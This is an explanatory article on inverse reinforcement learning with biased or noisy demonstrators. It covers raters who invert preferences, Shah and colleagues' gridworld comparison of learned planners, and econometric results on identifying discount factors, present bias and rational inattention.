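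Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, do without such questions. Each rater has a competence $\beta$ between −1 and 1 that multiplies the difference in reward, so a spammer who answers at random has $\beta = 0$ and a saboteur has $\beta = -1$. To make the solution unique, they centre the rewards and fix their spread. This removes the arbitrary shift and scale, but reversing the signs of both $r$ and $\beta$ still satisfies these constraints and leaves the product unchanged.

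In a real dataset of 250,249 comparisons, 4,091 people judged which of two faces was older. The new method ordered 79.21 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 79.01 per cent for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The dataset's creators had already removed people who failed on pairs with large age gaps, which left little room for improvement. The methods that estimate competence did clearly better only when Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers, who made up as much as 44 per cent of all raters.

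*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when the assumption about raters is false. Its method learns a reward for simulated behaviour and a positive or negative trust value for each rater. It starts from a reward of zero and equal trust in everyone, so its first step follows the majority. With three reliable raters and one who always preferred the worse option, it found the right direction in all 200 runs and learned to invert the fourth rater's answers. It found the wrong direction in all 200 runs when three of the four raters always preferred the worse option. With the reliable majority but a large random starting reward, it found the right direction in only 36 per cent of runs.

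Assuming that most raters are reliable doesn't protect against a bias they share. If all of them prefer longer essays whatever the quality, a method that treats agreement as a sign of reliability will rate them all as reliable. The learned reward will then be higher for longer essays, just as the greedy explanation counts a demonstrator's habits as things they want.

### Where the assumption fails

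The student with the late paper isn't close to optimal. Suppose the paper takes 23 of the 30 available evenings, handing it in on time is worth 10, and each evening off is worth 0.1. The best plan leaves seven evenings off and earns 10.7. The worst is to write for 22 evenings and stop one evening short of finishing, which earns 0.8. The student rests for 16 evenings, writes for 14, misses the deadline and earns 1.6.

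This is a loss of 0.92, so the loss under the negated reward is 0.08. An observer who assumes a loss of at most 0.1 will reject the true reward and accept one under which the student wants to miss the deadline and dislikes evenings off. Assumption 2a therefore fails when biases are strong, which is when an observer most needs to correct for them.

A shared planner offers some protection. If the student does well at most things, the average loss over many tasks may be well below one half despite the missed deadline. Reversing all the rewards would make this average loss large, so the observer can reject that reversal. But reversing only the reward for the paper would make the average loss even smaller, so the observer again has to rely on a preference for simple planners.

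Choosing a bound is also hard, because a loss is a difference in reward and the reward is what the observer is trying to learn. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while monitoring how well the learned reward performs on held-out data. But the observer needs a standard for judging that performance, and having the correct answers to held-out tasks would again mean knowing the rewards for those tasks.

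The observer cannot tell from the feasible set alone that a bound is too tight. The flat reward satisfies every constraint, so the set is never empty, even when the bounds conflict. If the observer assumes that the library student and the café student are both perfect, the method infers that the two places are equally good.

Poiani and colleagues give motor racing as a case where the observer might know the bounds. A racing team employs professionals, test drivers and beginners, so it can compare their lap times and estimate how much time each driver loses. But this works only because the team already knows that the drivers are trying to go fast.

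## The gridworld experiment that compared these assumptions

Researchers rarely know the true rewards of real people, so they usually can't check the rewards they infer. Shah and colleagues therefore tested the assumptions of known rewards and near-optimality on simulated demonstrators whose rewards and biases they had programmed. They also compared both approaches with the usual practice of assuming a particular planner.

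### Twelve demonstrators on a grid

Each task was a random grid of 14 by 14 squares, some of them walls. Seven squares had a positive or negative reward. The demonstrator could move in four directions or stay put, but a move sometimes took it sideways instead. The best plan was usually to go to the square with the highest reward and stay there.

One demonstrator plans optimally. Two discount the future hyperbolically, like someone who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but, once the 30 days are up, takes the $100 rather than wait another day for $110. The *naive* one doesn't foresee this change of mind, so it sets off for a large reward but reaches a smaller one on the way and stays there. The *sophisticated* one foresees the temptation and takes a longer, more dangerous route around the small reward. A *myopic* demonstrator plans only a few steps ahead, so distant rewards don't affect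 its plans. An *overconfident* one overestimates the chance that its moves will succeed and takes short cuts past squares with negative rewards, while an *underconfident* one makes long detours around them.

Each of these six had a version without noise, which always took the action it valued most, and a noisy version, which chose actions using the Boltzmann formula. For each of the twelve demonstrators, the observer had 8,000 policies from different grids. Each policy gave the demonstrator's choice in every square. Shah and colleagues averaged their results over ten runs.

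### A neural network as the planner

An optimal planner can solve such a grid by *value iteration*, which starts with a guess at the value of every square and applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values settle. Each update needs only the neighbouring squares, because a single move reaches no further. A *value iteration network* imitates this process with standard components of image-recognition networks. One layer computes the value of each action from the surrounding squares, the next picks the highest value, and the network repeats both steps a fixed number of times (ten in this experiment). The first layer's weights stand in for the transition probabilities, so training can move them away from the true probabilities, for instance to match an overconfident demonstrator's view of the grid.

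The observer can use gradient descent to adjust the weights, the rewards or both in small steps that bring the network's policies closer to the demonstrator's. Algorithm 1 learns the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then uses it to infer the rewards of the other 1,000.

Algorithm 2, which assumes a near-optimal demonstrator instead, has four steps:

1. Generate 7,000 random tasks with rewards and compute an optimal agent's policy for each.
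2. Train the network to reproduce these policies.
3. Keep the network fixed and find the rewards that best explain the demonstrator's 8,000 policies.
4. Starting from this network and these rewards, adjust both together to improve the fit.

For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same network to imitate either an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational agent, then kept the network fixed while inferring the rewards. Any difference in the results therefore came from the assumption, not the network.

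Shah and his coauthors scored each inferred reward by planning optimally for it and measuring how much of the true reward the plan earned, as a percentage of the maximum. Shah told Filan that the score depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward. A method could therefore score well even if the reward it inferred was wrong in most other squares.

### Known rewards against a near-optimal start

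The table shows the average scores for the six demonstrators without noise, the six with noise, and all twelve.

| Method | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal demonstrator | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Algorithm 1 (known rewards) | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Algorithm 2 (start from an optimal planner) | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
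| Algorithm 2 without the optimal start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Both algorithms beat both fixed assumptions on average, but this is weaker evidence that they learned biases than it seems. For the six demonstrators without noise, five of whom were biased, assuming optimality worked about as well as learning the planner. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square reveals where that square is, however odd the route.

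Noise made the larger difference. An observer who assumes optimality has to treat every slip as deliberate, and the score fell as low as 7.0 for the noisy overconfident demonstrator. Without its fourth step, Algorithm 2 is the same as assuming optimality, so the difference between those two rows is what joint training contributed. Joint training added 38 points for noisy demonstrators and less than half a point for the others, so Algorithm 2 seems mainly to have learned how noisy the demonstrator was.

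Algorithm 1 did learn something about bias. It scored 98.5 for the noisy naive demonstrator and 98.8 for the noisy sophisticated one, compared with 75.8 and 77.0 for Algorithm 2. These two cases account for its whole lead, since over the other ten demonstrators it averaged 87.7 and Algorithm 2 averaged 88.4.

Shah told Filan that he had expected known rewards to help much more. According to the original paper, the likely explanation is that Algorithm 2 started from an optimal planner, which was nearly right for most of these demonstrators, while Algorithm 1 started from scratch. The two assumptions are compatible, so an observer could start from an optimal planner and then train it on tasks with known rewards.

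Filan thought a starting point was a strange way to express the assumption that people are close to optimal, because its effect depends on how long training lasts and how large each adjustment is, which are unrelated to the demonstrator. A penalty for moving away from the optimal planner's weights would make the strength of the assumption explicit. Shah agreed that a penalty was probably better, and said the starting point was just the first idea he had tried.

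### The best predictions came with a worthless reward

The last row of the table gives the result of starting the network and the rewards from arbitrary values. This version did hardly better than planning for a random reward, which would earn about zero on average because the positive and negative rewards in the grids roughly balanced. It hadn't found the sign flip either, which would have scored far below zero.

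The published score is exactly 2.6 for all twelve demonstrators, which is odd for separate tests and may be an error. But a variant that alternated between training the network and training the rewards also did badly without the optimal start, scoring between −8.7 and −0.8.

Shah and colleagues then moved the walls, kept the rewards in place, and measured how often each learned planner and reward together predicted the demonstrator's next action. The version without the optimal start predicted best for all twelve demonstrators. For the optimal demonstrator, it was right 72.4 per cent of the time, compared with 63.6 per cent for Algorithm 2 and 62.0 per cent for Algorithm 1.

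One would expect this if training had relabelled the rewards and the network had learned to undo the relabelling. Together, the network and the relabelled reward still predict behaviour well after the walls move, but the reward is useless to any other planner. An observer who chose between these methods by the usual criterion, how well they predict new behaviour, would have picked the useless reward every time.

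Prediction can still be useful evidence if the reward is held fixed. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, consider a reward described by a few numbers $\rho$. Let $\pi_\rho$ be the person's policy under that reward, $\hat\pi_\rho$ the policy that the observer's model predicts for it, and $\hat\rho$ the reward the observer infers. They prove that

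$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\rho - \rho\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\rho(\cdot|s)\,\big\|\,\hat\pi_\rho(\cdot|s)\big)\Big].$$

The left side is the expected error in the reward. On the right, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the predicted action probabilities are from the person's, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant $c$ comes from a condition on how smoothly the probabilities change with the reward. Hong and colleagues show that without that condition, a tiny error in the model can produce a very large error in the reward.

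Both policies on the right use the true reward $\rho$. The bound therefore applies to a model that predicts well when given the true reward, which an observer can check only in tasks where that reward is known. Algorithm 1 trains its network to make this kind of prediction. The bound doesn't cover the comparison after the walls moved, which tested each planner with the reward the method had inferred.

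### What the approximate planner cost

Value iteration networks are imperfect planners. Shah told Filan that his network probably repeated its updates too few times to plan optimally. He had also worked out by hand which weights optimal planning would need, found that his design couldn't represent them, and added a layer. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) reports that in 24.6 per cent of states, a trained network failed to rate every valid move above every invalid one, such as walking into a wall. It also often got stuck and stopped moving.

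To measure how much using a network lowered the scores, Shah and colleagues replaced it with exact value iteration, smoothed slightly so that gradient descent would work. For the optimal demonstrator, the inferred reward then scored 98.1, compared with 86.9 for Algorithm 1 and 88.5 for Algorithm 2. (Their text gives 86.2 for Algorithm 2, but in their table that figure belongs to the variant that alternates between updating the network and updating the rewards.) They concluded that the loss from using a network was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias.

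That conclusion holds for demonstrators without noise. The exact planner made no allowance for bias, but it averaged 95.8 for these six, about nine points more than either algorithm. However, it matched only the optimal demonstrator exactly. It scored 8.7 for the Boltzmann-rational one and 71.9 over all twelve, well below both algorithms. An exact planner with the right amount of noise would probably have done much better, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

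A method can also learn a good reward while predicting actions poorly. The exact planner inferred the best reward of any method for the optimal demonstrator, yet it predicted only 25.7 per cent of that demonstrator's actions. This may partly be because several actions are often equally good, so even a correct model can predict one the demonstrator didn't take.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, reran the benchmark with the original code and added a method that has no planner. It trains a network on tasks with known rewards to turn a policy directly into a reward. Over 30 runs, it matched or beat Algorithm 1 for every demonstrator and came close to the maximum, so the policies evidently contained enough information to do better than Algorithm 1 did. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that Algorithm 1 loses accuracy because it has to approximate the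 planner and then work backwards through it.

This method does not need a near-optimal demonstrator. In a simulated robotics task, Schwarzer and colleagues had an arm circle the mirror image of its goal. The network had learned from known rewards how these movements related to the goal. A new policy trained on the inferred reward scored 0.93, compared with 0.96 for one trained on the true reward, on a scale where 0 is the starting distance from the goal and 1 is the goal itself.

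That result required 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled rewards each. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled rewards each, the score was 0.50. The method also works only if new demonstrators behave like those in the training data. It can't replace Algorithm 2, which has no known rewards to learn from.

### From simulated demonstrators to people

Each simulated demonstrator ran the same planning program in all 8,000 grids, so the design guaranteed that the assumption of a shared planner was true. Most of the demonstrators were also close to optimal. The experiment therefore tested how well the algorithms work when their assumptions hold, but not whether the assumptions hold for people. A real person may have several biases at once, including some that nobody has thought to program.

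The amount of data is also unrealistic, because no one could say what they would do in every square of 8,000 grids. Shah and colleagues note that their algorithms could learn from observed paths instead of complete policies, and they call the lack of real people and realistic tasks a core limitation.

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with people. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) describes a plan for a similar study. The researchers would learn each person's departures from optimal choice in some tasks, then use them to infer the same person's goals from the first part of a new path. They had not yet collected the human data for the grids.

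In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) ran the closest counterpart to Algorithm 1 with human participants. They gave participants four known rewards to pursue and asked them for feedback five times on each, such as a demonstrated path or a choice between two paths. They used this feedback to estimate each person's $\beta$, then used that estimate to infer unknown rewards. This worked better than using a default $\beta$ of 1, both in simulation and with real people, even when the mistakes were systematic. But $\beta$ describes only how reliably a person chooses well, not which mistakes they tend to make.

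Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating $\beta$ does more harm than underestimating it. The gridworld scores have the same asymmetry, with 47.4 when noisy demonstrators were assumed to be optimal and 74.6 when noiseless demonstrators were assumed to be noisy.

Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crashed before reaching pads that were off to one side. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players and mixed it with a near-optimal player in different proportions. As the network's share rose, the inferred position of the pad came closer to the true one. This suggests that a more accurate model of how people plan also improves the inferred reward when the mistakes come from real people, at least when the unknown part of the reward is a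 single number.

More recently, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) learned a reward together with part of the planner, namely how many steps ahead people look in each situation. They used data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Their method correctly predicted 64.7 per cent of actions in the road-crossing task and 71.8 per cent in the highway task, compared with 54.9 and 62.9 per cent for a standard method.

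Gains of nine or ten points in prediction are impressive, but in the gridworlds the worthless reward came with a lead of about the same size. The method's estimates of how far people look ahead also correlated with their own reports of anxiety and impulsivity. This is stronger evidence that the method learned something real about the planner, because the reports came from outside the tasks.

### Shah's later doubts

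By his interview with Filan in December 2020, Shah no longer accepted the argument that had led him to the project. He had thought that a superintelligent system would maximise some utility function, so the task was to give it the right one, and people's behaviour seemed a natural place to find it. He was now fairly confident that learning a reward from behaviour alone and then optimising it perfectly would not work. He still thought AI systems would have to allow for human biases at some point, but he was "not at all convinced" that this paper would matter for aligning advanced AI.

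He had also become more sympathetic to Boltzmann rationality, because he thought a model of human choice mainly needed to give better actions higher probability without ruling any out. He accepted that Boltzmann rationality would need more data than a model with the right bias and would probably still lead to wrong inferences from systematic mistakes.

Shah now favoured a system that is unsure what people want and keeps checking. Asked to design a city, it would read about city planning, survey the future residents and show its plans to whoever had requested them. Filan suggested that watching people attempt the task might supply a fifth of what such a system learned about their wishes, but Shah said he had imagined much less.

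## Restricting the biases to a known family

In the gridworld experiment, the network trained without known rewards or an optimal start could represent almost any planner, and the rewards it inferred were useless. Economists and psychologists usually consider only a *bias family*, a much smaller set of planners described by a few parameters such as a discount factor or a noise level, and estimate those parameters together with the reward. The observer assumes what kind of mistakes the student makes and learns only how large they are.

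### Which false explanations a family removes

Let $D_\theta$ be the planner with parameters $\theta$. Sharing a planner across tasks still allows an observer to relabel every reward by an invertible map $\varphi$ and undo the map inside the planner. Within a family, this gives a rival explanation only if the altered planner is also a member, so that for some parameters $\theta'$

$$D_\theta\big(w, \varphi^{-1}(R)\big) = D_{\theta'}(w, R) \quad \text{for every } w \text{ and } R.$$

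Consider the smoothed planner with an unknown inverse temperature $\beta$. If we multiply every reward by $k$ and divide by $k$ inside the planner, we get

$$D_\beta(w, R/k) = D_{\beta/k}(w, R).$$

For a positive $k$, this planner is also in the family, and the two explanations differ only in the scale of the rewards, which is usually harmless. For $k=-1$, it has inverse temperature $-\beta$. The observer can therefore rule out the sign flip by requiring $\beta$ to be positive, but this assumes that the student tends to choose what they want. The family also excludes a student who finds the best action and then takes the one listed just before it, because no value of $\beta$ describes that behavior. A planner that ignores rewards is in the family only if $\beta = 0$, which means the student chooses at random.

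The greedy explanation is harder to rule out. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is one of the parameters, the family normally includes $\gamma = 0$, which describes a demonstrator who looks only at immediate rewards. The reward $\log \pi(a|s)$ then still fits the behaviour.

A family can also leave several answers when no relabelling works for every reward, because the observer has seen only a few choices.

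### Cake today or fruit tomorrow

A café serves cake immediately but needs a day's notice for fruit salad. A student values the cake at $c$ and the fruit at $h = 1$, and chooses by the Boltzmann formula with a noise scale of 1. The student is *present-biased*, meaning they multiply every future reward by the same factor $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, regardless of the delay. (Economists usually write $\beta$ for this factor, but here $\beta$ is the inverse temperature.) The observer wants to learn both $\kappa$ and $c$.

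When the choice is between cake today and fruit tomorrow, the student takes the cake 57 per cent of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.3. When the student orders a day ahead, both rewards lie in the future, and the share of cake falls to 48 per cent, a log-odds of −0.1. This gives two equations:

$$c - \kappa = 0.3, \qquad \kappa\,(c - 1) = -0.1.$$

Substituting $c = \kappa + 0.3$ into the second equation gives $\kappa^2 - 0.7\kappa + 0.1 = 0$, which has two solutions. Either $\kappa = 0.5$ and the cake is worth 0.8, or $\kappa = 0.2$ and the cake is worth 0.5. Watching the student make the same two choices more times would not show which solution is correct, because both predict the same frequencies.

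Both solutions rank the fruit above the cake, so a friend ordering for the student would choose fruit either way. But the student loses 0.2 by eating cake under one solution and 0.5 under the other. If keeping the student away from the cake causes a loss of 0.3, doing so is worthwhile only under the solution with the 0.5 loss.

A third choice settles the question. On a day when both desserts are on the counter, the log-odds of cake are $c - 1$, which is −0.2 under the first solution and −0.5 under the second. The student would take the cake 45 per cent of the time or 38 per cent. This choice also lets the observer drop the assumption that the fruit is worth 1. With $h$ unknown and only the first two choices, every $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 fits. For example, $\kappa = 0.8$ fits if the cake is worth 2 and the fruit 2.125. With all three choices,

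$$\kappa = \frac{\kappa\,(c-h)}{c-h} = \frac{-0.1}{-0.2} = 0.5,$$

and the first choice then gives $h = 1$ and $c = 0.8$.

The noise scale cancels out of this ratio, so the observer can learn the present bias without knowing how noisy the student is. Its sign cancels too. A student with an inverse temperature of −1, who values the cake at −0.8 and the fruit at −1, makes the same three choices and has the same $\kappa$. The observer can therefore find the right bias but infer a reward with the wrong sign.

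The calculation also assumes that the cake is worth the same on every occasion. If its smell makes the cake more enjoyable when chosen on the spot than when ordered ahead, the student's change of mind may reflect a preference rather than a bias.

### One parameter too many

Longer tasks have far more unknown rewards than a choice between two desserts. For the student's paper, 600 rewards for writing remain unknown even with resting as an anchor action. The policy also contains 600 numbers, but the discount factor $\gamma$ is a 601st unknown. For any $\gamma$ below 1, exactly one set of rewards for writing reproduces the policy.

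Econometricians have known this since Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002). Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, report that researchers usually respond by setting the discount factor to a plausible value such as 0.95, or by assuming a convenient formula for the reward. So even with a small family of planners, the observer has to restrict the reward too.

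An *exclusion restriction* assumes that some variable changes the future consequences of a choice but not its immediate reward. For example, the student might have ten pages left to write with either twelve or twenty evenings to go. If an evening of writing is equally tiresome in both cases, any difference in how often the student writes must come from how they weigh the future.

Abbring and Daljord describe a study of American drug insurance that relies on the same idea. Patients paid a quarter of their drug costs while their total for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and the full price between $2,510 and $5,726. A short-sighted patient cuts back only after reaching $2,510, while a far-sighted one who is close to that total late in the year cuts back earlier. The restriction is that a given medicine is worth the same to the patient whether their total so far is $1,000 or $2,400.

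Suppose that action $a$ has the same immediate reward in states $s_1$ and $s_2$, and that the anchor action $a_0$ is worth zero everywhere. Abbring and Daljord show that all the information about the discount factor is then in one equation:

$$\log\frac{\pi(a|s_1)}{\pi(a_0|s_1)} - \log\frac{\pi(a|s_2)}{\pi(a_0|s_2)} = \gamma \sum_{s'} \Delta(s')\, V_\gamma(s').$$

The left side is the difference in behaviour. Choosing $a$ over $a_0$ changes the chance of moving to $s'$, and $\Delta(s')$ is how much larger this change is in $s_1$ than in $s_2$. $V_\gamma(s')$ is the value of state $s'$, which the observer can compute from the observed choices for any given $\gamma$. The equation no longer contains the rewards, so $\gamma$ is the only unknown.

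This equation lets the observer test the greedy explanation, that the student looks only at immediate rewards. At $\gamma = 0$ the right side is zero, so the observer can reject that explanation if the student writes more often when the deadline is near. But if writing under pressure is itself exciting or unpleasant, the restriction is false and the conclusion doesn't follow.

One exclusion restriction may not be enough to find the discount factor, although researchers often assume it is. The equation can have more than one solution because $\gamma$ appears twice, once in front of the sum and once inside the values. Abbring and Daljord construct a task with three states and two actions in which the left side is 0.04 and both 0.34 and 0.95 solve the equation. A person with $\gamma = 0.34$ cares much less about the future than a person with $\gamma = 0.95$, but the two states differ more in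 what is at stake for them, by about 0.12 rather than 0.04, so both values of $\gamma$ give the same left side. The two solutions also imply different rewards.

In general, the equation narrows the discount factor to a set of isolated values, only finitely many of which lie outside a small neighbourhood of 1. The solution is unique if the effects of today's choice disappear after one further step. For example, a bus company ends up with the same new engine next month whether it replaces the engine only then or both now and then. The values beyond the next step then cancel, and the right side becomes $\gamma$ times a known number. Each additional exclusion restriction gives another equation, and if all the restrictions are true, the true discount factor solves all of the equations.

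Exclusion restrictions can also be tested, which is an advantage over fixing an anchor. If no discount factor solves the equation, the observer knows that something in the model is false.

### Present bias and patience together

The student at the café had a present bias but no ordinary discounting. Most economists who study present bias combine the two, so that a plan is worth

$$r_0 + \kappa\gamma\, r_1 + \kappa\gamma^2 r_2 + \kappa\gamma^3 r_3 + \dots,$$

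where $r_t$ is the reward $t$ days from now. This is *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*. Like the hyperbolic discounting of two gridworld demonstrators, it makes people change their minds as a reward comes closer.

*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) extends the method of exclusion restrictions to this family. Without such restrictions, every pair of $\kappa$ and $\gamma$ again has exactly one set of rewards that fits. Two restrictions give two equations, the minimum for two unknowns. Apart from degenerate cases, they leave at most $(T - t_a)(T - t_b)$ pairs in a task with $T$ periods, where $t_a$ and $t_b$ are the periods in which the restrictions apply. For the student's thirty evenings, restrictions on the tenth and twentieth would leave up to 200 pairs. In a task without an end, the limit is the square of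 the number of states. In either case, the actual number may be as low as one.

The observer needs at least three periods to tell $\kappa$ and $\gamma$ apart. On the second-to-last evening, a student weighs the next day by the product $\kappa\gamma$, so a student with $\kappa = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ and a student with $\kappa = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ both weigh it by 0.45. One evening earlier, they also weigh the next day equally, but they weigh the day after that by 0.405 and 0.225 respectively.

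Even then the two parameters are hard to tell apart in practice, because they enter the equations in nearly the same way. Abbring and colleagues found that they could estimate the product of the two precisely, but not each parameter separately. They suggest looking instead for direct evidence of changes of mind, such as a person's willingness to limit their future options for no immediate benefit. For example, a student who asks a flatmate to hide the television until a paper is finished gives evidence of this kind that a month of observing them write and rest might not. To their knowledge, nobody has yet built this evidence into a formal method for such models.

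The same paper describes how margarine purchases can provide exclusion restrictions. The price of a rival brand doesn't affect how much a household enjoys the brand it buys today, but it affects what the household can expect to pay if it gets used to a different brand. An earlier analysis of these data, with ordinary discounting, gave a weekly discount factor of 0.41. At that rate, a benefit four weeks away counts for less than 3 per cent of its value. Shoppers may be that impatient, but it seems more likely that few of them think about future margarine prices at all. In a family with only a discount factor, this inattention can only be represented as impatience.

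*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2022) obtains a single answer for tasks with a fixed end, under stronger conditions. The person must know the true transition probabilities and correctly foresee their own present bias, and the rewards must stay the same in every period. With $J$ states, the observer must know $J-1$ pairs of state-action combinations whose immediate rewards are equal, and must have data from at least $3J - 1$ periods. The observed choices must also vary enough over time for the equations to be independent. For the student's paper, with twenty possible numbers of missing pages, the observer would need data from at least 59 evenings, but the student has only thirty.

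Tsubota tested the method on simulated people making choices over 16 periods. With 10,000 people and a true $\kappa$ of 0.85, the estimates of $\kappa$ averaged 0.83 with a standard error of 0.20, which is too imprecise to distinguish these people from others with no present bias. The method estimated the reward far more precisely, with standard errors of 0.012 and 0.004 for its two unknown numbers, 0.5 and −0.2. An observer who cares only about the reward may therefore not need a precise estimate of the bias, at least when a simple formula describes the reward.

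Yao and colleagues found something similar for experts who share a reward but differ in patience. In a toy task, when the experts never made random errors, the method learned discount factors of about 0, 0.35 and 1. These ranked the three experts correctly by patience, though they were not the true values. The learned reward transferred well to new tasks, with an average error of 0.009. The researchers count errors above 0.5 as poor.

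The obvious method picks the reward and discount factors that make the experts' actions look best by the widest total margin. Yao and colleagues showed that it can assign the same discount factor to experts who behave differently, which contradicts the premise that patience explains the difference. They fixed this by requiring each expert's choices to be strictly better than the alternatives in some states. They also proved that, for noisy experts, maximising the probability of the observed behaviour can return parameters that fail to reproduce the experts' policies even when other parameters would succeed.

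All the results on present bias so far assume that people foresee their own temptation, like the sophisticated demonstrator in the gridworlds. According to Tsubota, his method cannot identify how naive a person is, because naivety depends on what people expect themselves to do, and the observer sees only what they actually do. In 2015, Hanming Fang and Yang Wang published an identification result for partly naive people in a study of who goes for mammograms, but Abbring and Daljord later showed that its main proof was incorrect. Another group has since proved identification for a three-period model with a particular set of exclusion restrictions.

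### False beliefs and temptation

A student may start a paper late out of impatience or because they underestimate the work. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) defines a family of models that includes both errors. Its parameters are the person's beliefs about the world, the noise in their choices, how steeply they discount future rewards, and whether they discount at all and, if so, naively or with foresight. A reward $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1 + kd)$ of its value, where $k$ is the strength of discounting. The observer starts from a uniform prior over a limited range for each parameter and for the rewards, then uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations best explain a person's path.

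In their main example, Alice is looking for lunch. She takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but just before reaching it she stops at a doughnut shop instead. Another branch of the same shop was closer to where she started, so neither a steady preference for doughnuts nor a steady preference for the café explains her whole path. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality has to treat part of the path as a mistake. But the path makes sense if Alice is a naive discounter who prefers the café from a distance but gives in to the doughnuts on the way. Under that assumption, the observer can also bound how much she prefers the café. She must prefer it to the doughnuts, or she would not have set out for it, but not by so much that she could have resisted them.

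Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnuts. If a noodle shop on the way is closed and she may not know this, she might instead have been heading for noodles and settled for the café. Her path is evidence that she likes noodles if she believed the shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if she knew it was closed. The method keeps both possibilities and records which preference goes with which belief. Observing a second walk, after Beth has seen that the shop is closed, could help to distinguish them.

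With this approach, an observer can infer that a person prefers the option they chose less often. In a set of three walks, the person eats doughnuts twice and goes to the café once, by the long route. A model in which preferences don't change over time implies that the person prefers doughnuts. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café, and this rises if the observer's prior gives less weight to very noisy behaviour.

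Evans and colleagues had no true preferences to check these answers against, so they compared them with human judgement. In one experiment, 120 people saw two earlier visits to the café and knew that the walker was well informed. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's path, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. In another experiment, people without this background explained the paths in their own words, 31 for Alice's and 40 for Beth's. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. Without the background, the model also rated temptation lower, because temptation fits the paths only for a narrow range of rewards. The model's three leading explanations were the same as people's.

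When 50 people saw the three walks, 54 per cent inferred a preference for the café, close to the model's 0.59. But the reported margin of error is 7 percentage points, so this doesn't show that most people would agree with the model. The first two experiments are better evidence that people explain behaviour by specific biases. Agreement with people shows that the model makes the same assumptions about people as they make about one another, which is useful if those assumptions are right. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than such agreement.

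They also don't prove that their family is identified, and existing proofs cover fewer biases. Abbring, Daljord, Iskhakov and Tsubota all assume that people know the true transition probabilities. Yonghong An, Yingyao Hu and Ruli Xiao proved in 2021 that exclusion restrictions can identify false beliefs about those probabilities together with the reward, but they assumed that the observer knows how people discount the future. Neither kind of result applies to a student who both underestimates how much work the paper will take and overvalues tonight's leisure.

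Uncertainty can make the observer's task easier. In *inverse decision theory*, an observer watches people make yes-or-no decisions without knowing the facts, and infers how they weigh one kind of mistake against the other. Suppose getting wet is three times as bad for the student as carrying an umbrella for nothing. The student should take an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 25 per cent. The observer learns a lot about this threshold from days with forecasts of 20 or 30 per cent, but nothing from days when the forecast is certain. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that preferences are easier to identify when decisions are more uncertain. Under such uncertainty, an observer can identify the exact trade-off even for someone whose decisions are not optimal.

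### Paying for information

People may hold poor information because better information takes effort. In models of *rational inattention*, a person doesn't know exactly what each option is worth and chooses how much to find out. Information has a price $\lambda$ per unit, and the person weighs it against the better choice it allows. If the options turn out to be worth $v_1, v_2, \dots$, the probability of choosing option $a$ is

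$$P(a \mid v) = \frac{p_a \exp(v_a/\lambda)}{\sum_{a'} p_{a'} \exp(v_{a'}/\lambda)},$$

where $p_a$ is how often the person would choose $a$ on average, over all the values they considered possible beforehand. The formula comes from Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay. It differs from Boltzmann rationality only in the weights $p_a$, which carry the person's expectations into the choice.

An observer who ignores these weights will mistake expectations for preferences. Suppose a student picks the north canteen over the south one 80 per cent of the time because it is usually better. On a day when the two are equally good, the formula still gives an 80 per cent chance of picking the north one. An observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality with the same $\lambda$ would conclude that the north canteen's food was better that day by $\lambda \log 4$, or about $1.4\lambda$.

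How much the observer can recover depends on what they know about the person's beliefs. If the beliefs are correct, $p_a$ is the average frequency of each choice, which the observer can see. If the beliefs may be false, $p_a$ depends on expectations that the observer doesn't know. Kristensen and Zhu (2026) prove in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models* that the systematic part of the rewards is still identified if the known parts of the payoffs vary enough. The observer can also identify the beliefs if people don't also differ in ways the observer can't see. If they do, the observer has to assume that people's beliefs are not too far from the truth.

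Another limit is that $p_a$ can be zero. A student who is convinced that the south canteen is never worth the walk won't go there, so the quality of its food has no effect on the student's behaviour.

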